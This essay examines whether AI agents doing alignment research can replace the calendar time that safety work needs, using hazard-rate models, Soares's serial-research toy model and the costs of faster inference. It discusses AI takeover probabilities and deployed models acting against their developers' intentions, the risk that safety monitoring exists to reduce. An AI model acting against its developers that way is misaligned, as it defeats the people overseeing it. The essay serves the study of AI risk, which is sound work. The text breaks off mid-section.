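# Can automated alignment research replace the calendar time that AI safety needs?

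## Why the order of research steps matters for AI risk

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Its best-known branch, alignment research, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. For most of the field's history, people did this work at the speed of human thought. Many of them worried that capability research, which makes AI systems more capable, might produce systems beyond human control before anyone knew how to align them.

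AI systems can now do part of both kinds of research. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. If such agents can complete a long chain of research steps much faster than people can, computing power might replace years of work that could not be shortened before. That would undermine an argument in some economic models of AI catastrophe, in which safety is knowledge that builds up over time and late spending cannot fully make up for lost years. The argument needs a way to add up risk over time and a reason why extra researchers cannot always finish the work sooner.

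### Adding up danger

The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01, or 1 percent a month, for a year. Over the twelve months, this adds up to a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent, which leaves about an 89 percent chance of survival. The probability of catastrophe is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier months.

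Over longer periods the gap between H and the probability grows. Ten years at 1 percent a month give an H of 1.2 and a 30 percent chance of survival, while fifty years give an H of 6 and a chance of about one in 400. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative hazard stays finite, so the world must eventually grow ever safer. Under a constant hazard rate, however low, cumulative hazard grows without limit.

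Policy proposals already use these units. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which includes the option of a legal cap on existential risk, for example 1 percent per company per month. In its worked example, AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover over an 18-month takeoff, the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group offers these numbers as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about how fast the takeoff would go and how hard alignment is.

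A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or an average hazard rate of nearly 8 percent a month. Safety research that halved the hazard rate throughout would lower the probability by only a third, to 50 percent. Halving the rate again would lower it to 29 percent. When the probability starts high, the first halvings of the hazard rate reduce it by noticeably less than half.

### Danger per month and danger per step

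The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk is the danger of being in a certain situation, and it grows with the time spent there. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk is the danger of moving into a new situation, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

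Writers disagree about whether AI poses mainly step risk or both step risk and state risk. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that risk would jump when people create the first superintelligent system and then probably stop growing, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the system could prevent further ones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, argues that AI poses both kinds of risk. In Gan's account, training a stronger model is dangerous however fast the frontier moves, and a model already in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. This mixed account fits better with a technology that arrives as a series of ever stronger models, each used for months before the next replaces it.

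For AI, state risk accrues with each month spent at a given level of capability, and step risk with each gain in capability. Suppose that moving up one level carries a step risk of 0.10, and that each month before the move carries a state risk of 0.01. A developer who takes ten months to move up faces a cumulative hazard of 0.20, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking twenty months instead raises the hazard to 0.30 and the chance of catastrophe to 26 percent.

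Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this observation. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and safe levels lie ahead, then moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and lowers total risk. Slowing down helps only if something useful happens in the extra months, most obviously safety research. How much that research helps depends on how long its results last.

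### Safety as spending and safety as knowledge

Safety can be what economists call a flow, meaning that it lasts only as long as a society keeps giving something up for it. Safety works this way in the main model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where a planner decides at each moment how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate at that moment, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection.

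Research results behave more like a stock. Gan treats methods for aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them as knowledge that keeps lowering the hazard of later, stronger models after the research ends. Gan's equations multiply the hazard rate by e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge. AI companies have both forms of safety. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs computing power ahead of time, to do the science, while other work needs it at runtime, for example to monitor models more closely. Monitoring is a flow because a company loses the protection the same day it switches its monitors off, whereas a better training method stays available.

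A two-year example with invented numbers shows how much the order of research steps matters. The hazard rate is 1 percent a month in the first year and 4 percent a month in the second, because stronger systems have arrived.

| Safety effort | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 45% |
| Flow that halves the hazard in year one, then stops | 0.54 | 42% |
| Knowledge that halves the hazard, ready at the start | 0.30 | 26% |
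| The same knowledge, ready after 12 months | 0.36 | 30% |
| The same knowledge, ready after 18 months | 0.48 | 38% |

The flow has little effect because it ends before the dangerous year begins. The knowledge helps a great deal, but its value falls with each month of delay because a developer who has the money cannot go back and protect the months that passed before it had the knowledge.

All this assumes that what researchers learn from today's models still holds for later ones. If each new generation of models makes the old methods useless, the stock of knowledge decays and starts to behave like a flow. Gan treats this as an assumption that affects the results, and points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

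If knowledge is worth more the earlier it comes, the natural response is to hire more people to get it sooner. This works well for some research.

### Work that more people cannot shorten

Work is serial when each step needs the result of the previous one, and parallel when it can be divided among many people who all start at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. They can't do this in ten minutes, however many engineers they send in. The engineers have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and adding more engineers doesn't remove the wait between rounds. Having two teams do the same research also helps little, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

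In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that "friendly" AI, his term for AI that stays safe as it improves itself, would need mathematics and deep insight, while developers could build unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. Extra people and faster computers would then speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He concluded that slower economic growth was good for safety, and said he preferred worlds where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to worlds where it was due in 2035. A year later Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, included "serial depth" among the considerations for deciding when work on existential risk does the most good.

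The version of the argument that people still cite is numerical and comes from Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supposes that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) takes 1,000 person-years of research.

- 900 of these person-years come in five-year chunks that people can work on side by side. 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares also allows for waste: 1,800 people would need ten years if only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and those only half the time.
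- The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Every chunk is a chain, and nobody can get to the end of it in less than 25 years.

The four chains can run in parallel, so 184 people could finish the whole programme in 25 years. Of these, 180 would be done after five years, and the other four would work for another twenty. The 180 would do nine tenths of the labour, but their work doesn't affect the finishing date, so the programme would still take 25 years with 10,000 people.

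If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have one year to spare. If something then brings AGI forward by two years, all four chains will be one year short of completion when it arrives. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence", even if the same event also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work, because enough staff would have finished that work in time anyway. He was responding to researchers who occasionally told him that their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He argued that two units of alignment progress for one unit of capability progress can be a terrible trade if the alignment progress is parallel work and the capability progress reduces the time left for serial work.

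The all-or-nothing result in this example comes partly from the way Soares set it up, because a chain that is 24 years long provides no benefit. In a hazard model where knowledge lowers danger gradually, losing two years would remove only some of the benefit. Which model is more accurate depends on how much of the benefit a nearly finished theory of alignment would provide, which could be anywhere from none to most of it.

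### Why alignment might be serial

Soares thinks some alignment work is serial and some can be done in parallel. Observing how current models behave parallelises well because thousands of people can do it at once, and he can imagine a large number of researchers working out how an artificial mind thinks in this way. He thinks the serial part is the search for the right concepts, meaning a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation good enough to aim a powerful system at a chosen goal. He places much of modern alignment work between the two.

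His evidence comes from the history of science. He doubts that general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry could have happened without a researcher withdrawing for years to rework the basic ideas. He also thinks that fields tend to form around subtly flawed framings. A new generation learns the flawed framing, gains enough technique from it to see what is wrong, and is young enough to try another approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however large and well funded the field becomes.

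Soares was answering people who expected alignment to get easier at the last moment, when there would be dangerous systems to study and the best minds would turn to the problem. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that there would then be far more researcher-years, but argued that there would still be only a few calendar years.

In February 2023 he added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He observed that each new researcher with a strong vision set off in a new direction, and that Yudkowsky's programme gained nothing from that of Paul Christiano, another leading figure in the field. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double one visionary's speed, but if every direction takes 30 years, pursuing a hundred of them at once does not shorten the wait.

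Research paths differ in length, and Soares concedes that pursuing more of them should bring the finish forward a little. The gain shrinks quickly with each added path. If path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, a single path takes 30 years on average, the shortest of four takes 24, and the shortest of nineteen takes 21. No number of paths brings the time below 20 years. Some readers were more hopeful about adding people, because most research directions fail and more researchers make it likelier that someone is pursuing one that works. Others partly blamed the field's habit of rewarding people for inventing a new formalism over building on an existing one. If they are right, better institutions could recover some of the lost time.

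### The objections

Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theoretical physics, and a reader pointed out that few human activities are as serial as those. Engineering work is much easier to split among many people, as the pace of technology in wartime shows. The reply in the thread was that alignment was not yet engineering, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle, and that once somebody did, many engineers could work on it in parallel. Both sides expect a serial stage followed by a parallel one, but they disagree about how much of the serial stage remains.

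Another reader thought the distinction between the two types of work was too sharp. The five-year chunks also have a minimum length, the reader argued, so the toy model contains short and long chains, and research in general is more or less parallel. A third commenter observed that much of the work that turned out to be a serial bottleneck had looked parallel beforehand. The two types are therefore hard to tell apart in advance, which weakens any advice to do the serial work first. Yudkowsky had received a related objection in 2013, when a reader of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* argued that institutions such as peer review let many people share work that is naturally serial. *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, a short discussion from 2020, cites an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim that safety research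 is harder to parallelize.

One reader asked a more damaging question for the argument, whether capability research has a serial core of its own. If it does, researchers who speed up only its parallel part do not bring AGI much closer, and the trade Soares attacks does less harm than he thinks. The reader suspected that Soares saw few serial years left before AGI because he expected developers to reach it by scaling up existing methods. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter went further and thought chip-making was more serially limited than safety research, because the semiconductor industry had so much money that it had probably exhausted the gains from adding people, while safety research had hardly any money. Trammell now applies the point to AI research as a whole. He argues that experiments have a serial depth because training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones,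 so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any single experiment.

Some safety research may also depend on progress in capabilities. One commenter on Soares's note defended research into the inner workings of neural networks by pointing out that some of it needs capable models. People couldn't make sense of the filters learned by small image networks trained on handwritten digits, but they could interpret most of the filters in larger networks trained on a big collection of photographs. If a safety step requires a stronger model, delaying capability research also delays that step, so the serial time saved is worth less.

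The last of these replies is the most relevant to automated research. The commenter wrote that Soares's argument is persuasive if success means a complete theory of alignment, but that a rough craft might be enough for AI systems about as capable as people. If progress beyond that level were slow, those systems could help align their successors, which could help align the next generation, so that alignment always stayed one step ahead. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity" and thought it would probably require, in practice, an agreement not to build systems more powerful than anyone knew how to align.

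Under that plan, AI systems would work through the long chains instead of people. The 25 years in the toy model cover human thought and the training of a new generation that can see past the old one's mistakes. Both could take less time for AI systems. As Trammell notes, new copies of an AI system can start work without years of education. At present, however, the copies' biases are highly correlated, which makes them a poor substitute for a new generation of researchers.

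Using AI to speed up safety research would help much less if capability research sped up equally. If AI systems could go through the safety research steps 25 times as fast, each of Soares's chains would take one year, and losing two years out of 26 would no longer matter. But if the same systems also ran capability research 25 times as fast from the beginning, AGI would arrive after twelve and a half months instead of 26 years, and the safety researchers would finish only two weeks before that.

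## How existing hazard models treat time

In Soares's example, the 25-year chains take 25 years no matter how much anyone spends. Economic models of catastrophe differ in whether they include such a limit. In some, risk depends on a society's current spending on safety, and more money can make up for most of the lost time. In a newer model by Li Gan, safety knowledge grows month by month, and even using all of a developer's computing power speeds up that growth less than threefold.

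### Safety as part of current output

Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of the Trammell and Aschenbrenner paper alone in 2019, and later authors often cite it in a 2020 version. In that draft the hazard rate is

δ·C^ε·H^(−β)

where C is the economy's total output of consumption goods and H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution control, non-proliferation treaties and protection against leaks from laboratories. (H has this meaning only here. Everywhere else it is cumulative hazard.) The exponents ε and β measure how strongly each kind of output affects the danger, and δ sets the overall scale. If β is 1, doubling the output of safety goods halves the hazard rate immediately. Cutting output back to its old level doubles the hazard rate again just as fast.

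Workers produce this flow of safety goods using safety technology, a stock of ideas that scientists keep adding to. But if every worker left the safety sector, the output of safety goods would be zero, however advanced the technology was. Past research makes today's safety effort more productive but can't replace it.

Calendar time enters the model through the production of ideas. The number of new safety ideas per year depends on the number of safety scientists raised to a power λ, which is above 0 and at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many scientists make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many scientists. In both cases a large enough workforce can reach any speed, so the model includes no work that must be done in sequence. In the long run, years matter because the population grows and supplies more scientists.

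Aschenbrenner also gives safety research and consumption research the same λ, so the model doesn't include Yudkowsky's worry that safety work is harder to divide among many people. A smaller λ for safety research could represent it. With a λ of 0.5 for safety and 1 for consumption, quadrupling both groups of scientists would double the speed of safety research and quadruple the speed of consumption research.

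The hazard rate in this model depends on how much the economy produces, not directly on how fast production grows. A reader in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* tested this with two extreme cases. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the model's hazard rate would stay constant and the danger would keep adding up, but the reader expected the rate to drop to nearly zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. If the economy jumped instantly to the end of growth, humanity would almost certainly survive in the model because the dangerous period would take almost no time, but the reader expected such a jump to be very risky. The model includes only state risk and leaves out the step risk the reader had in mind.

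The model favours speed partly because, as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and scientists into safety. With moderate parameter values, the hazard rate first rises and then falls, and faster growth makes the fall come sooner. If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe is certain in the long run whatever people do. The mechanism has little bearing on an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months, because population and wealth would have to change a great deal in that time for it to matter.

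### Spending before a deadline

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a single danger that either strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. The probability that it strikes is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ0 is 1 percent and φ is one half, so half a percentage point of risk remains no matter how much people spend. Jones sets α by assuming that spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

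If a country spends a tenth of its GDP on safety each year for ten years, the total is one year of GDP, so the removable risk falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percent and the total risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Spending a fifth of GDP a year for five years has the same effect. On this accounting, a country that did nothing for the first half of the decade could catch up completely by spending a fifth of GDP a year in the second half.

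In this model, money spent late reduces risk as much as money spent early. No catastrophe can happen before the end of the period, so protection gained early has no added benefit. The risk reduction also depends only on total spending, with no minimum time for turning money into results. Jones sets the period at ten years and also tries values from five to twenty. The length affects the risk reduction only because a longer period allows more years of spending.

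These simplifications suit his question, which is how much to spend rather than when. His baseline answer is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which by the formula would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. But if safety research contains long chains of steps that must be done in order, money spent in the final few years will do less than the formula implies, and some of it may do nothing.

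### Knowledge that grows by the month

Gan models the takeoff period of a single AI developer. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at its end. At full speed the developer gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, using half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Safety knowledge starts at zero and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s)

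Safety productivity, σ, is the knowledge that one month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent. σ could vary with capability, but in the baseline it stays at 0.086 a month. Since the hazard rate is proportional to e^(−S), a month of research cuts all later hazard by about 8.3 percent. A year of research leaves about 36 percent of it, as Gan also notes in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

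The function y(s) describes what happens when safety gets a different share of compute, s:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05)

The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer finds out by studying the models it has already released. The rest depends on compute and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share only doubles this part. The table converts this into the time research needs to halve the hazard rate at a given capability level and pace of progress.

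| Share of compute for safety | Learning speed, y(s) | Months to halve the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual share) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 55% (safety takes over all research compute) | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 100 percent multiplies the speed of learning by only 2.74. Buying more chips doesn't increase the speed, because it depends on the share of compute, not the amount. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a 5 percent share contains twice as much compute after half a year, but safety knowledge still grows at 0.086 a month.

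Capability research, by contrast, speeds up with more compute and with more capable models to help with the research. Quadrupling compute doubles its speed. Compute grows eightfold during the 18 months, which makes capability research 2.8 times as fast, and better models multiply its speed by another ten. At full speed, capability research is therefore 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, while a month of safety research adds no more at the end than at the start.

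This assumption is pessimistic for anyone who expects AI systems to do safety research too. One possible defence is that larger models may cost more to study, so a constant share of a growing budget would pay for about the same number of experiments. Gan presents the assumption as a modelling choice that affects the results, and also tries a version of the model without it.

Knowledge then enters the hazard rate:

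hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state risk per month, and k(F) is step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace of progress, dF/dt, gives step risk per month. During a pause, dF/dt is zero, so only state risk remains.

Whether extra months of research outweigh the state risk they add depends on when they come, because the danger is so uneven. At full speed the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is a rate: 1.20 for a whole month means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in that month.)

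In some versions of the hazard model, knowledge becomes obsolete. Gan ties this loss to gains in capability rather than to elapsed time. For example, half of what the developer learns from the first AI model might no longer help with the last one. Developing faster doesn't preserve more knowledge, because a given gain in capability makes the same fraction obsolete at any speed.

### The shortest time to meet a risk ceiling

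Gan uses these equations to calculate the minimum time a developer would need to reach the final level of capability without exceeding a ceiling on the hazard rate. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies combined, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

- Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
- To cut it 57-fold, e^(−S) must be 1/57, so S must be ln 57, or about 4.05. This is the same as halving the hazard rate 5.8 times.
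- Knowledge grows fastest when all compute goes to safety research, at 0.086 × 2.74, or about 0.236 a month.
- Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives 17.2 months.

At the usual 5 percent share, acquiring the same knowledge would take 47 months. Increasing safety compute twentyfold cuts that by 30 months, but nothing in the baseline model can shorten the remaining 17. A developer with ten times as many chips would also need 17.2 months. Late spending therefore can't replace lost time in the model. If a regulator discovers the problem one year before the final system is due, no amount of spending can meet the ceiling on schedule.

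The minimum is also optimistic because it assumes all compute goes to safety research for the whole period, leaving none to build the final model, and because it counts only state risk. At the end of a full-speed path, step risk is as large as state risk, so a developer on that path must halve the hazard rate once more, which takes at least another 2.9 months.

The 17.2-month minimum fits within the 30 months the scenario allows, which consist of 18 months of full-speed development and a delay of up to 12 months, after which a rival might catch up. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline assumes, the minimum would exceed 30 months and no plan could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator would have to choose its rules without knowing whether safety research was productive enough to satisfy both.

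### Where the numbers come from

The calibration is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says its numbers are not estimates. It takes the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the number of leading companies and the year of delay from the project's worked example. The value of σ is based on the project's judgement, in the same example, that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

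To turn that last judgement into a monthly rate, Gan further assumes that the regime consists of a twelve-month pause, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute, followed by the full-speed path. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause adds 0.018 because the first model is not very dangerous, so the knowledge gained that year must reduce the hazard from the full-speed path from 1.386 to 0.493. Reducing it to 35.6 percent of its original value in twelve months requires a σ of 0.086.

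All of the improvement from 75 to 40 percent therefore counts as the result of one year of research. If part of it came from something else, such as assessors blocking the most dangerous projects, research would be less productive than it is in the model. Halving σ while leaving the dangers unchanged would double the minimum time, to 34.4 months.

The 57-fold cut is only as reliable as σ. To infer the dangers without safety knowledge, Gan starts from the 75 percent figure and removes the protection that a full-speed developer would have built up along the way. With a 36-month takeoff, the corresponding numbers imply a 254-fold cut and a minimum of about 24 months. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same formula would require only a 12-fold cut, which takes 10.5 months. But Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion when trying lower probabilities,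 which leaves the 17.2 months unchanged.

The assumptions about compute have somewhat more evidence. Gan cites accounts from the AI company Anthropic showing that its spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, compared with about 9 percent in the scenario. But the square root in y(s), the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute, and the tenfold gain from better models are all assumptions. The 17.2-month figure is much more useful for showing how a minimum time arises than as a forecast.

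### Letting compute buy time

The baseline has a minimum time because it fixes the rate at which a given share of compute produces knowledge. One can relax this assumption by letting σ rise with capability, by letting learning depend on the amount of compute, or by multiplying the speed of safety research directly. The table compares the minimum times, with the required knowledge held at 4.05. The 17.2 months is Gan's result, and the other figures are new calculations that put the scenario's numbers into the changed equations.

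| Assumption about safety research | Minimum time in months |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.2 |
| σ triples by the final level, and all learning happens there | 5.7 |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute | 12.5 |
| Learning grows with compute, and the developer starts with four times as much | 7.7 |
| Safety research runs twice as fast (v_S = 2) | 8.6 |
| Safety research runs ten times as fast (v_S = 10) | 1.7 |

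Safety research may become more productive as AI models become more capable, because they may be better research assistants and better objects of study. Gan cites Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. In one version of Gan's model, this productivity, σ, triples between the first level of capability and the last.

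However, the developer cannot achieve the 5.7 months in the table, because the tripled rate becomes available only with the final and most dangerous model. If it does all its learning on the first model, it still needs 17.2 months. At full speed, the improvement also comes late, because capability rises slowly for about a year and covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. With a tripling σ and the usual 5 percent share, a full-speed developer finishes with 2.13 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, which is still well short of 4.05.

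In another version of Gan's model, the compute-dependent half of learning speeds up as compute grows. Its speed is multiplied by the square root of the growth in compute since the start, so it doubles every year. This lowers the minimum time to 12.5 months, and starting with more compute now shortens it further. A developer would need 7.7 months with four times as much starting compute and about 1.9 months with a hundred times as much.

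Growing compute also reduces the delay caused by less productive research. Halving σ would raise the minimum from 12.5 to about 20 months, whereas in the baseline it would double to 34.4 months. With growing compute, the later months contribute so much that a modest extension makes up for a large shortfall.

In the compute-based version, however, the minimum time shrinks towards zero with enough chips, as if researchers could run every experiment at once and never had to wait for a result before choosing the next one. This describes parallel work with diminishing returns. Gan's baseline does have a minimum time, but it leaves out the amount of compute. Neither model contains a chain of research steps, so neither can show how quickly AI systems would complete one.

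**A multiplier on the speed of research.** The speed-up factor v_S does this more directly:

dS/dt = v_S·σ(F)·y(s)

If AI systems complete the same sequence of research steps v_S times as fast, the minimum becomes 17.2/v_S months. Gan's model has no such multiplier, so this formula and the two results in the table extend it. A twofold speed-up would halve the minimum, whereas fourfold growth in compute saves no time in the baseline. A tenfold speed-up would bring the minimum below two months.

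Dividing by v_S is correct only if every part of learning speeds up equally, including the half that needs no dedicated compute. Some of that half comes from watching how released models behave, and customers won't necessarily use those models ten times as fast. If only the compute-dependent half became ten times as fast, the minimum with all compute in safety research would be 2.1 months instead of 1.7. The difference is larger at the usual 5 percent share, 8.5 months instead of 4.7, because learning without dedicated compute makes up more of the total.

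The multiplier also doesn't measure safety gained. The probability of catastrophe depends on v_C too, because faster capability research leaves fewer months to learn. The equation includes v_S and σ only as a product, so AI systems that finish ten times as many research steps a month produce no gain if each step adds a tenth as much reliable knowledge.

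## How compute buys faster thinking, and what the speed costs

A developer with spare computing power can run more copies of a model or make each copy think faster. More copies can do more parallel work in the same time, but only faster copies shorten serial chains such as Soares's. The multiplier v_S for a long research chain therefore depends mostly on how fast a single copy can work.

Running twice as many copies of a model costs about twice as much. The price of extra speed is less obvious, and comes from how language models produce text.

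### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The model makes one pass through all its layers to write each token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes in a row, and adding chips doesn't let the model start token 500 before it has token 499. The model reads faster than it writes because all the tokens of a prompt exist from the start, so it can process them at the same time.

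In each pass, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Once they fetch a parameter, they can use it for many customers' tokens with little extra time, so AI companies serve customers in batches. But the chips must also fetch a stored record of each customer's conversation, so every added customer makes the pass slightly longer for everyone.

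Suppose a model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes, each customer's record takes up 1 gigabyte, and the chips together can read 10,000 gigabytes a second. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the time spent on arithmetic.

| Customers in the batch | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per token (100 customers = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 | 50.5 |
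| 10 | 11 ms | 91 | 909 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 400 | 50 ms | 20 | 8,000 | 0.6 |

Cutting the batch from 100 customers to 10 generates each customer's text 1.8 times as fast but makes each token cost 5.5 times as much. Cutting it from 10 to one adds only 9 percent more speed and multiplies the cost per token by another nine. No customer can get more than 100 tokens a second from this hardware at any price, because reading the parameters alone takes ten milliseconds per token.

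### Ways past the limit

Faster memory raises the limit directly. The chip company Cerebras makes processors from whole silicon wafers, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the 900,000 cores. At the stated bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, the cores can read all of that memory in about two microseconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer, so Cerebras splits its layers across several. Each token must pass through all the wafers before the model starts on the next, but the model can make up to 750 of these passes a second.

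Smaller models can run faster because they have fewer parameters to fetch. In February 2026 OpenAI previewed a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on the same type of hardware, and said it generated more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*. A weaker model may need more steps for the same problem, or fail at it, so tokens per second can overstate the gain. Speed also depends on more than size. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists guaranteed minimums of 100 tokens a second for the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, 70 for the middle one and 80 for the most expensive.

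In speculative decoding, a small model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and a large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It can do this because, as when reading, it can process the tokens it is given in parallel. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. In the standard version, the output has the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone.

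If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model guesses k tokens at a time, each pass yields an average of (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) tokens. With a at 0.8, four guesses give 3.4 tokens per pass and ten give 4.6, but the average can't exceed 5 however many guesses the small model makes. With a at 0.5, the maximum is 2. The method does extra computation in parallel, some of which it discards, to reduce the number of serial steps. It probably helps most with routine text and code, where the next token is easy to guess, and least with the original parts of a research argument.

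### What AI companies charge for speed

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds. The prices below are for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026, and come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Service | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Batch jobs | $20 |
| Background requests, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background requests, finished within 2 hours | $28 |
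| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast | $120 until the end of February 2027, then $240 |

OpenAI's *Fast mode* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives a figure of up to eight times for Ultrafast on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges six times the standard price for Ultrafast on that model.

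To see what these multiples mean in hours, suppose a research problem takes 10 million tokens of reasoning, each depending on the ones before. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra's standard speed at 54 tokens a second. Costs in this example include only the price of output tokens.

| Service for GPT-6 Astra | Time at the advertised maximum | Price |
|---|---|---|
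| Standard | 51 hours | $500 |
| Fast | 21 hours | $1,000 |
| Ultrafast | 6.4 hours | $3,000 |

Going from Standard to Fast saves about 31 hours at $16 per hour. Going from Fast to Ultrafast saves another 14 hours at about $140 per hour. Even $140 an hour is small compared with the cost of keeping a research team waiting, but each hour saved costs much more as speed increases, as in the batching example.

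Each saved hour probably costs more than this, since "up to" speeds are maximums. OpenAI's 2.5-fold claim is for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second is 14 times that model's standard speed, the standard speed is about 54. Fast mode's guaranteed minimum of 80 is only 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, each saved hour in the example above would cost $29.

These prices also aren't an exact measure of how much hardware the speed uses, because they include profit margins, discounts and scarcity. When Anthropic launched a fast mode for its Claude models in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison 2026, *Claude*). The price fell to twice the normal price in May, according to the user guide claudefa.st. The advertised speed-up hasn't changed. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost $80 per million output tokens in fast mode and $40 at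 standard speed (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

Anthropic's *Fast mode* reports that the gain is mainly in how fast the model writes, and much less in how soon it begins. An agent that reads long files and writes short commands will therefore gain less than the headline figure. Anthropic also recommends the standard speed for long autonomous tasks, "where speed matters less". That advice suits a customer who leaves an agent to work overnight, but for a developer trying to finish safety research during a short takeoff, long autonomous tasks might be where speed matters most.

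### From a month of lead to years of research

In 2023 the researcher Lukas Finnveden estimated how much alignment research an AI developer could do during a short pause. He imagined a cautious group of developers a few months ahead of its rivals. The group keeps its lead until further progress would be too dangerous, then stops improving its models and uses them all for alignment research for as long as the lead lasts.

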